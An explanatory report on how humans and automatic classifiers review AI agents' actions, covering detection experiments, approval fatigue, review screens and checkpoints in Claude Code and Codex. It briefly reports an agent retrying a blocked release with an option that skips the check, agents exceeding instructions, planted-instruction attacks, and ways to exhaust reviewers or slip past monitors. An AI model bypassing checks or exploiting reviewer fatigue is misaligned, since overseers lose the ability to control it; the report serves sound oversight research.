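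| Reviews before she tires | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, sending the reviewer every action is less safe than sending her about two thirds or three quarters of them. Each harmless action she examines leaves her less reliable for the dangerous ones that follow. With a fixed detection rate, the basic cost rule leaves out this effect. When the shop reviews everything and detection falls from 60% to 40%, the loss it prevents on the 50 largest refunds falls from $810 to $540, a $270 cost of reviewing the other 950.

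The result follows from an assumed fatigue curve, which Turan says is simulated and not fitted to real reviewers. The decline of two points per review, the floor of 20% and the perfect detection at the start are all invented values. A real reviewer would make some mistakes when fresh, but she might tire much more slowly or recover after a break. With a capacity above 125, she would never tire within this set of actions, and sending her every action would be safest. The percentages are therefore no guide to how much a team should escalate, but the model does give a reason to measure detection at different workloads before adding reviews.

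Turan also had three language-model personas label the 125 actions as safe, needing approval or forbidden. The cautious persona labelled 45 actions safe and the pragmatic one 87. These are not human judgements, but if people disagree about which actions are wrong, p has no single value to use in the calculation. This is less of a problem for refunds, because an order number or an amount is usually either right or wrong.

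Attackers could also exploit a reviewer's fatigue. In another of Turan's simulations, an attacker hides one malicious action behind a series of harmless ones. If the system sends 88% of the harmless actions to a reviewer with a capacity of 25, then 50 harmless actions give the malicious one a 40% chance of approval. If the system sends only 26%, the reviewer catches the malicious action every time until the attacker has added about 100 harmless ones, but by 250, sending fewer actions no longer helps. Against the refund agent, a fraudster might send dozens of small, plausible complaints before a large false one. Reviewing only large refunds would keep the small complaints out of the employee's queue, but the fraudster could then keep every false claim just below the limit.

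## Experiments on whether reviewers catch errors

The shop's detection rate of 60% was an assumption. Researchers measure real rates by planting errors in an agent's work or in its requests for approval and counting the ones reviewers catch. In four experiments published in 2026, reviewers caught between 39% and 76% of errors, depending on the task and what the screen showed them.

### Four experiments with agents

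Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people who knew at least basic Python to write six short programs with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed an automatic check in two, and passed the check but contained a hidden defect in two. The instructions warned that the check covered only basic functions. One program with a hidden defect added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. A participant could find this defect by reading the code or by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero.

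Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects, or 39%. The share ranged from 8% for the hardest program to 75% for the program with the refunds, so the average depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied Magentic-UI, a computer-use agent that browses the web to answer questions. Twelve employees of a large technology firm judged whether its answers were correct, half of them with the ordinary screen and half with a redesigned one. They could look things up themselves and had about five minutes per answer. The paper's averages imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each screen.

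In the other two experiments, participants decided whether to allow an agent's actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 people who had to approve or reject every action blocked 60% of these seven. However, some of the seven may have been welcome. In this group, 88% allowed the assistant to call the airport to confirm a flight, and excluding that action raises the share blocked to 68%.

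*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 80 volunteers each reviewed 12 requests from an agent, half of which broke a restriction the user had set at the start. In one example, the user allows the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor report.csv, which looks harmless unless the reviewer knows it contains raw invoice data. Volunteers caught 45% of the violations with the simplest screen and 76% with the most detailed one.

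| Experiment | People | Cases with an error | Errors caught | Correct proposals rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissanayake and colleagues, hidden defects | 36 | a third, plus a third with visible failures | 39% | not reported |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, both screens | 12 | half | 54% | 4% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 | 39% | 60% | 6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, four screens | 80 | half | 45% to 76% | 8% to 14% |

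Errors are far more common in these experiments than among the shop's refunds, 2% of which are wrong, so the detection rates are probably too optimistic for the shop. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for a target in cluttered pictures. The participants missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Hossain and colleagues warn that reviewers who rarely see a violation may behave differently from their volunteers, and recommend varying the share of violations in future experiments.

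### Why errors get through

A reviewer can miss an error because she didn't look, didn't know what to look for, or ran out of time. In the coding experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues recorded what people did before they accepted the defective code, which helps distinguish these causes.

| How the review went | Hidden defects left in the code |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic check alone | 6 |
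| Made only general checks, such as running the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible but different problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |

More attention might have helped with the failures in the first two rows, which account for 29 of the 43. It would probably have helped less with the other 14, in which people were already testing specific risks. The 23 general checks are hard to classify. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and didn't seem worth more effort, while others asked the agent to check its own code or write the tests. Some of them may not have known which test to run.

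More skilled programmers also resolved more of the hidden defects. Beginners resolved 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) describes a similar habit among working developers, some of whom treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct.

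Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Anyone who found a defect also had to spend time fixing it, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes would have been enough to resolve the remaining defects.

The web agent's users sometimes spotted a problem but couldn't correct it. In an earlier study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 12 people used the agent to compare the prices of annual passes and daily tickets at an aquarium. In six cases, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none got the right answer. An approval screen with only "approve" and "reject" would at least have let those three stop the action, so detection may be easier in approval than in this kind of work.

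Reviewers' confidence is a poor sign of whether they have missed an error. In 34 of the 43 failures in the coding experiment, participants rated their confidence that the program met all its requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. A shop that had a second employee check a refund only when the first felt unsure would miss most errors of this kind.

People may also have no reason to suspect the agent. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), by Li, Dai and colleagues, 303 people worked with agents that an attacker had secretly manipulated, for example by hiding instructions in a job applicant's CV. Of those who had seen only a general warning at the start, fewer than one in ten reported noticing anything unusual. Alerts that interrupted the work seemed to help, but most people still noticed nothing. These figures come from a questionnaire after the tasks, so they can't be compared directly with the share of actions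 that reviewers reject.

### Automation bias and human-AI combinations

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had people monitor instruments in a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, people who had it were more likely to miss the event than people working without one. They also followed wrong advice that their instruments contradicted. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's proposal despite available information that contradicts it.

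People can also rely on automation too little. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) cites Parasuraman and Riley (1997), who describe how people misuse or neglect automation when they misjudge how much to trust it. It also cites work by Buçinca and colleagues suggesting that people accept a machine's recommendation when checking it takes more effort than relying on it. If so, putting the customer's complaint next to the proposed refund will probably do more than telling the shop's employees to be careful.

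The broadest evidence comes from a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. Its 106 experiments compared people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Some later papers incorrectly cite this as showing that combinations do worse than either people or AI.

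The losses were concentrated in tasks where people had to make a decision. Combinations of people and AI tended to gain when the people were better than the AI and to lose when the AI was better. A plausible reason is that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to overrule the AI. A checkpoint that helps now may therefore become harmful as agents improve. But in most of these experiments a person received advice and made the final decision, and few involved an agent waiting for permission to act. For the shop, the relevant comparison is between the agent with a reviewer and the agent alone, so a reviewer can be worth having even if she would handle refunds worse than the agent does.

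People supervising an agent can also do better than people working alone. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) compared supervisors with people working alone on websites that contained manipulative designs, such as preselected options and trick questions. Supervisors avoided 10 of the 16 designs more often, four equally often and two less often. Each figure comes from a small group, so the differences for individual designs are unreliable. Many supervisors avoided a trap without noticing it, because they stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected. They paid attention mainly to what the agent had selected, and reported noticing slightly fewer manipulative designs than people working alone.

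### What the review screen shows

The four screens in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues gave reviewers increasing amounts of help. The first briefly described the action, and the second added the tool's exact inputs. The third also showed the user's original restriction and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but organized them around the action's consequence. It might show that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would now go to the auditor, with links to the relevant steps. The reviewer had to decide whether this broke the restriction.

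| Screen | Violations caught | Legitimate requests rejected | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact inputs added | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Restriction and full log added | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, arranged by consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the facts. The further gain from arranging them is uncertain. After adjustment for differences between tasks, reviewers approved 7.9 percentage points fewer violations with the fourth screen than with the third, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. With either screen, reviewers approved 7 of 30 violations that depended on a chain of several steps.

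According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line, which is closer to the first two screens than to the last two. A reviewer can also read every character of a command and still miss what matters, for instance when the command runs a script whose contents she can't see.

The better screens also led people to reject more legitimate requests, which matters when errors are rare. Suppose the shop replaced the first screen with the fourth and its employees behaved like the volunteers. On a day with 1,000 refunds, 20 of them wrong, they would catch about 6 more wrong refunds and reject 57 more correct ones. At $150 per wrong refund and $20 per mistaken rejection, the shop would save about $925 and lose about $1,140. If it reviewed only the 50 largest refunds, where 3% are wrong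 and each wrong one costs $900, it would save about $416 and lose about $57.

These calculations probably overestimate the number of mistaken rejections, and may also overestimate the number of errors caught, because people who see a violation in half of the requests have good reason to be suspicious. A shop could check this by measuring both rates with its own employees and a realistic share of wrong refunds.

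A clearer screen can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues first tried three ways of summarising the web agent's work. Reviewers recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The questions differed between designs, so these percentages aren't directly comparable. But people who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart makes the process look tidy while hiding mistakes within a step.

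The researchers then built the redesigned screen around the list of requirements and assumptions. Reviewers who caught a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average, down from 271 with the ordinary screen. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, but this small gain came entirely from two fewer mistaken rejections. When reviewers accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new screen and 3.6 with the old one. The new screen marked requirements as complete with green ticks even when the agent had wrongly claimed to meet them, which may have contributed to the false confidence.

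The same danger applies to the consequence screen, since Hossain and colleagues gave their volunteers only correct statements. In practice, software has to work out the consequence from the agent's records, and in a separate test the researchers' software detected 107 of 120 violations. They haven't yet tested whether people would notice a wrong or incomplete statement. For refunds, it would be safer to show the customer's own words and both orders than a statement that the order matches the complaint.

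### Fewer requests and approval fatigue

Yan's experiment tested two ways of asking reviewers less often, which should help if they become careless as requests pile up. In one group, a language model let eight of the 18 actions through and asked the user about the other ten, including all seven that went beyond what the user had asked for. Users blocked 54% of those seven, slightly less than the 60% blocked by people who were asked about every action. The difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign that sparing people eight harmless requests made them more careful.

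The other group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They received 10.9 requests on average but blocked only 40% of the extra actions. Of the 148 that went through, rules automatically allowed only 15. Users approved the other 133 when asked, because they had chosen "ask" for 81% of their rules and then usually said yes. The higher approval rate has several possible explanations, because Yan had to add more people to this group without random assignment, and people who had chosen "never" didn't see the requests at all. Setting the rules also took time, and the total time saved was too small to distinguish from chance.

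Yan's sessions lasted about 11 minutes and those of Hossain and colleagues about 20, both too short to show how approving refunds all day affects an employee. The fatigue curve in Turan's model was an assumption, and so is the one in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), a paper on authorising agents' actions. Its simulations led to the sensible conclusion that reducing the number of prompts helps only if the ones that matter are kept.

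There is some indirect evidence of approval fatigue among people who use agents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, in some cases to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. The reports can't show how common this is among all users, but they suggest that people may respond to too many requests by switching the checkpoint off, after which it catches no errors. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a paper about software practitioners, adds that repeated approvals may come from habit or fatigue, so a harness shouldn't treat them as a sign of growing trust.

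Medicine has better measurements. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) analysed how 112 primary care clinicians responded to computer alerts about drugs and reminders about recommended care. The likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder during the same visit. Repeated reminders about the same patient also made acceptance less likely. But clinicians did not become less responsive to a newly introduced alert over time, which suggests that the number of uninformative alerts did more harm than long exposure.

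A doctor who ignores an alert goes ahead with a prescription she chose after seeing the patient. The comparison with agents is limited in an important way, because an employee who approves a refund without reading it goes ahead with the agent's choice, and nobody has examined the case. Ignoring an alert can also be the right decision, so the fall in acceptance doesn't measure a fall in the detection rate. The shop can reasonably infer that it should remove repetitive requests, but it can't use the 30% in its cost calculation.

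### Judging first, planted errors and second reviewers

To counter automation bias, a system can ask the reviewer for her own judgement before it shows the machine's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and other ways of making people think before they accept advice, such as a delay. These designs reduced people's reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most. In the shop, an employee could read the complaint and pick the order herself before seeing the agent's choice. This would take her seconds for a complaint about a cracked lid, but to check a long computer program the same way, a reviewer would have to write the program herself.

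Planted errors can be used to measure how often reviewers catch mistakes, and they may also keep reviewers alert. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes mixing harmless but wrong proposals into the reviewer's queue and having the system block them before they take effect. The shop could add a few false refunds each week to measure its detection rate under normal working conditions, when errors are rare.

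It is less clear whether planted errors would also improve detection. In the coding experiment, participants resolved 28% of hidden defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the next three, after seeing how their programs had really performed. Their later tests were better targeted and they recognised more of the defects these tests exposed, though they didn't check more often. Every participant received this feedback, so practice could explain some or all of the improvement.

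Any extra alertness may also be brief. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Only six people faced that second sequence, and across the whole experiment participants did about as well on hidden defects after a visible failure as before one (40% and 39%). The result is a reason to test planted errors at different intervals, but it is too weak to show what the interval should be.

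Two reviewers who each catch 60% of errors would together catch 84%, but only if they work independently. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed nurses giving more than 5,000 doses of medication to children in hospital. Where the rules required a second nurse to check, they found no significant link between double-checking and fewer errors. In nearly all cases the second nurse already knew what the first had concluded, so the checks were rarely independent. If a second employee at the shop sees that a colleague has already approved a refund, 84% is a large overestimate.

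Software can also act as the second reviewer. Hossain and colleagues used their monitoring software to block actions without asking anyone. With an agent based on Llama-3.1-8B, the number of harmful actions carried out in 120 manipulated runs fell from 52 to 6, while completed legitimate runs fell from 104 to 100. In separate tests, the software detected 86% of violations spread over several steps, but only 64% when some of the agent's records were missing. It also needs a stated restriction to check each action against. It could stop a refund above the price of the order, but not a refund for the wrong grinder, because it would have no rule against that.

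### Green's objection to nominal review

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that call for a person to oversee an algorithm's decisions. He takes findings like those above as evidence that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them, and argues that the policies therefore make matters worse. An agency can adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm and point to the human reviewer as a safeguard. If something goes wrong, the blame falls on a reviewer who had little chance of preventing it, instead of on the agency or the supplier.

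Green proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, before they adopt the algorithm. The public could then review that decision.

One partial answer to Green's argument is that reviewers do more than catch errors. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) distinguishes several roles for people in automated decisions, including giving reasons, treating those affected with dignity and taking responsibility. A customer may reasonably want a person to explain a refused refund even if that person rarely finds a mistake. But a shop that employs someone to explain decisions shouldn't claim that this person makes the payments safe.

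In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Laux (2023) accepts much of the criticism and proposes institutions that check the overseers too. Shi and DiFranzo show that outsiders can currently learn little about such arrangements. Of the 63 public papers and documents about agents they examined, 37 gave clear information about monitoring records, 6 about where checkpoints are placed, and 4 about whether the checks are independent. Developers may have controls that they don't describe, but outsiders can't assess those.

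The measured detection rates support Green's first claim only in part. Reviewers who catch 45% of violations are far from reliable, but they could still be well worth paying to check large refunds under the cost rule in the last section. His second claim depends on how having a reviewer changes what the organisation does. If 2% of an agent's refunds are wrong and reviewers catch 45% of those, 1.1% of refunds still go out wrong. If having reviewers makes the shop feel safe enough to switch to a cheaper agent that gets 4% wrong, 2.2% go out wrong, more than the 2% the first agent would have let through without a reviewer.

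## Where deployed agents stop for approval, and how people respond

An employee can stop a wrong refund only if the agent waits for her decision. A checkpoint in the harness is more dependable than an instruction telling the model to request approval before it pays, because the harness runs the tool calls and can hold the refund even when the model fails to follow the instruction.

### How the harness holds a call

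When the model returns a call to `pay_refund`, the harness checks the call against its rules before running it. If a rule requires approval, the harness saves the run, shows the proposed call to an employee and waits for her decision. It then makes the payment if she approves, or returns her refusal to the model.

Saving the run takes some care, because the employee may answer hours later, after the program running the agent has shut down. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* explains how the hosting company handles this for agents that write code to call their tools. The developer marks a tool as requiring approval. When the agent's code calls that tool, the harness saves the tool's name and inputs in persistent storage and stops. Once someone approves, the harness reruns the code from the beginning. It takes the results of completed calls from its log instead of repeating them, so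 the agent doesn't pay the same refund twice.

The reviewer also needs enough information to decide. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends storing the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the likely consequences before notifying anyone. One method it covers passes the whole tool call to the customer's own application, which can change the inputs. The shop's employee could then correct order 20397 to 20418 and approve the payment, whereas a yes-or-no prompt would only let her reject it.

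An instruction to the model affects only how likely the model is to ask for approval, whereas a rule in the harness applies to a tool call whatever led the model to make it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, point out that OpenAI optimises its coding agent, Codex, to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval step as one more obstacle. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a case from the company's incident log, in which a check stopped a software release and the agent tried again with an option that skips the check. Text in a customer's message could also lead the model to ignore its instructions.

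However, the harness can pause only the calls that pass through it, and it must be active before anything runs. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, outsiders found three weaknesses in Claude Code that let a project's files run commands before the user had agreed to anything. Anthropic fixed them by not reading a project's settings until the user confirms that they trust the folder.

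### When nobody answers

AWS advises teams to set a time limit for approval, after which the request goes to a second reviewer or the system defaults to a safe action, usually blocking the agent's action. In one of Cloudflare's examples, the system sends a reminder after four hours and alerts a manager after a day.

Code can easily mishandle an approval request that nobody answers. Cloudflare's time limit example takes an empty result to mean that nobody answered and stops the run with an error. Its basic expense approval example also has a time limit but omits this check. If the wait ended with an empty result there too, the program would process an expense that nobody had approved.

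Blocking is a sensible default for refunds because it delays the customer by a day at most. But it can do harm when the agent is halfway through a job. If the agent has cancelled a customer's old order and the system then blocks the replacement, the customer is left with neither order. In that case, the checkpoint should come before the cancellation and cover both steps.

### What triggers a stop

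A harness needs a way to pick out the calls that a person should see. The shop has four obvious options, and they would have handled the mistaken €129 refund differently.

| Trigger | Rule for the refund agent | Would it stop the €129 refund? |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed list of tools | Ask before every `pay_refund` | Yes, along with every correct refund |
| An amount limit | Ask before any refund above €150 | No |
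| The tool's labels | Ask before any tool labelled destructive | Only if the developer labelled it so |
| A model's judgement | Ask if the refund doesn't seem to fit the complaint | Perhaps, if the model can see both orders |

A fixed list is the easiest to test because the same call always gets the same treatment. An amount limit is almost as simple, but it also needs a running total, or an agent could pay €300 in three parts without anyone seeing it. The labels in the Model Context Protocol save the developer from sorting every tool by hand. They are only hints, so the shop could reasonably use a label to add a stop but shouldn't rely on a label to remove one.

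AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts actions into three tiers. Low-risk, reversible actions run automatically. Medium-risk actions also run, but the system notifies an operator. High-risk or irreversible actions wait for approval. A gateway between the agent and its tools enforces the tiers. The middle tier is useful only if the operator can still intervene after being notified. For example, she can cancel a refund that is waiting for a scheduled batch, but not an instant payment that has already gone through.

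AWS's guidance is inconsistent about small changes. Under the three tiers, an agent could correct a note on a customer's record without approval, because the change is minor and easy to undo. AWS's security guidance, however, sets a baseline of one reviewer's approval even for low-risk changes. A company that followed the security guidance would get many more approval requests.

In the same security guidance, AWS advises against letting a language model decide which tier an action belongs to. If the model reads the same untrusted content as the agent, an attacker can write text that makes a dangerous request look harmless. AWS therefore recommends that fixed rules determine the final tier, with a model's assessment as an optional addition. But fixed rules can't be used to judge whether a refund fits a complaint.

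Users often add their own exceptions by permanently approving a kind of action. AWS recommends limiting each exception to a particular command, set of inputs or resource, and never approving a whole class of actions. But Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own users allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets the agent run any program it can write in Python.

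### Magentic-UI

Microsoft's Magentic-UI, the web agent from the experiments on reviewers, uses both fixed rules and a model's judgement to decide when to ask for approval. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a component called the action guard, for which the developer marks each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file always needs approval, and scrolling never does. Clicking a button might open a menu or place an order, so a language model checks each click and decides whether to ask the user.

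To measure the value of human help, the researchers tested the agent on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. The agent answered 30.3% correctly on its own and 51.9% with a simulated user who had a written plan for each question, though it asked this user for help in only 10% of the tasks. With a simulated user who had no plan but ran on a stronger model, it answered 42.6% correctly.

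These figures are encouraging about human help in general, but they don't measure the effect of the action guard. Language models simulated both users. They commented on the agent's plan, helped when it got stuck, and answered the question themselves if the agent gave no answer. The better-informed user answered 18% of the tasks this way, so part of the gain may come from its own answers. The simulated user also gave away the answer in about 6% of the tasks in which the agent produced one.

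Twelve people then tried the system for an hour each. Some wanted to approve payments, emails and subscriptions, but six thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping cart. This fits the cost rule, since removing an item from a cart takes a second. Four wanted the option to change the agent's next action, as well as to approve or reject it.

### Claude Code and Codex

When Anthropic launched Claude Code, the agent could read files freely but had to ask before changing a file, running most commands or using the network. Anthropic has since added auto mode, in which software makes most of these approval decisions. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic announced it as the default for new sessions on several subscription plans from 14 August. In October, Anthropic said it would extend the default to most of its other Claude apps.

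In auto mode, read-only tools run immediately. Edits to files inside the user's project do too, because the user can review and undo them later. Most other actions, including commands and web requests, go to a classifier, a language model that allows or blocks each one. The classifier first makes a quick decision, leaning towards blocking, and then reasons at more length about the actions it flagged. In Anthropic's test on 10,000 real tool calls, the quick check alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding the second step reduced this to 0.4%.

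If the classifier blocks an action, the harness sends the agent the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the harness stops and prompts the user. If there is no user, it ends the run.

Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but removes the agent's explanations and the tool results. The agent's explanations therefore can't sway the classifier's decision, and instructions hidden in a web page don't reach it. This answers much of AWS's objection, but it also removes information the classifier may need. A similar classifier at the shop would receive a complaint about a grinder and a refund for order 20397, but not the search result showing two grinders, so it couldn't detect the mistake. It would also treat the customer's messages as the user's wishes, which is reasonable when the user is a programmer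 working on her own files but dangerous when the user is a stranger asking for money.

Codex runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and network addresses it can reach. It works without asking inside the sandbox and must request approval for anything outside it. In a mode called Auto-review, a second agent handles these requests instead of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits don't change. If the second agent refuses a request, Codex must find a safer way or ask the user. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the company requires its own staff to use the sandbox, and Codex needs approval before it contacts an unfamiliar internet domain.

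Sandboxes can remove most permission prompts without handing the review to another person or a model. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports 84% fewer prompts in internal use after Claude Code got a sandbox. The sandbox's limits apply to every program the agent starts, so the agent can't escape them by putting a command in a script. Anthropic stresses that a sandbox has to restrict both file and network access. An agent with unrestricted network access could send out private files, and one with unrestricted file access could tamper with the sandbox to reach the network.

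Trębacz and colleagues give a snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI that shows how the layers work together.

| What happened to the action | Number |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox | 9,280 |
| Went to the automatic reviewer, which approved it | 713 |
| Reviewer refused, and the agent found another way | 4 |
| Reviewer refused, and the agent asked the user | 3 |

Without the automatic reviewer, users would have had 720 approval requests instead of three. OpenAI's claim of roughly 200 times fewer stops comes from this comparison. The sandbox contributed more by keeping 9,280 actions from needing any review.

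### What users do with the prompts

Anthropic and OpenAI are measuring their own products here, often in posts that promote a new feature, and outsiders can't check the data.

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's announcement of August 2026. Two earlier posts gave 93%. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that many people click through permission prompts by reflex. Reflex may explain part of the difference, but people often reject a plan just because they want the work done differently, for reasons of taste as much as safety.

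Many users have also reduced the number of prompts they see. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules to allow certain commands, and nearly all of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. The 97% therefore covers only the prompts that people had left on.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used the product around ten times. A turn is the stretch from when Claude starts working until it stops. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but have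 moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

That reading is plausible, but other explanations also fit the figures. The study was published in February 2026 and covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have differed from the others from the start. People who switch off approval prompts also lose the chance to say no at the prompt, so they have to interrupt instead. People interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction in 32% of cases, and because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. These are good reasons to interrupt, but they don't show that people stop dangerous actions in time.

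The agent can also stop itself. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. About 11% of its stops were to get approval or confirmation before an action. Such stops are a useful addition to a checkpoint, but like any behaviour of the model, they aren't guaranteed.

Anthropic also had Claude classify nearly a million tool calls by other companies' agents. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Anthropic couldn't always tell real actions from tests, and it might not see reviews in a customer's own software. About half of the calls came from software engineering, where most mistakes are easy to undo, so the irreversible share may well be higher in customer service. In the grinder complaint, one of the refund agent's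 four calls was a payment.

### Why a high approval rate proves little

Reviewers who approve 97% of requests might have an excellent agent or be half asleep. In the notation of the cost rule (p for wrong proposals, d for detection, f for mistaken rejections), the approval rate is:

1 − d × p − f × (1 − p)

Very different situations give the same result:

| Wrong proposals | Detection rate | Correct proposals rejected | Approval rate | Wrong actions let through per 1,000 proposals |
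|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 100% | 0% | 97% | 0 |
| 1% | 50% | 2.5% | 97% | 5 |
| 20% | 15% | 0% | 97% | 170 |

The automatic reviewer in Codex approved about 99% of requests, a higher share than Claude Code's users did. Most of what a coding agent asks to do is harmless, so even a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of it. A high approval rate therefore doesn't show by itself that a reviewer has stopped paying attention.

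To tell the cases apart, someone has to know which proposals were wrong. In a coding study, Anthropic created a known wrong proposal by changing the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command partway through each session. The 1,053 participants were professional testers hired through a research firm. They rejected the command 143 times (13.6%). Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

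The testers caught about 17% of the commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. This is more direct evidence of approval fatigue in people who supervise agents than the problem reports and medical alerts provide. It isn't conclusive, because Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the commands appeared, and testers who got through 50 prompts may have been hastier to begin with.

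The rate on people's own projects is probably higher than 13.6%. The testers worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing to lose if a file was deleted, and some may have assumed that any command in a study must be safe. Anthropic also doesn't explain how it picked the commands. If they resembled the examples in the classifier's rules, the 89% would overstate the classifier's performance.

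The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier let through. If each tester had reviewed whatever the classifier allowed, the combined detection rate would have risen only from 89% to just under 90%. People who saw one prompt a day might do better than people on their fiftieth prompt, but the study doesn't test that.

### How often automatic reviewers are wrong

Both companies have tested their reviewers on several sets of dangerous actions.

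| Company and type of case | Dangerous actions stopped |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | 83% |
| Anthropic, 1,000 invented attempts to send out private data | 94.3% |
| OpenAI, invented cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | 90.3% |
| OpenAI, invented cases of planted instructions, three types of attack | 99.3% |
| OpenAI, planted instructions, all types of attack | 90.2% |

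The percentages can't be used to rank the two products, because the cases differ. The 83% figure comes closest to ordinary use, but with 52 cases the true rate could be from about 70% to 91%. Anthropic collected these cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the set omits mistakes that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history.

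Anthropic had two outside firms test auto mode. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs tried 72 attacks that planted instructions in content the agent would read, running each one ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review.
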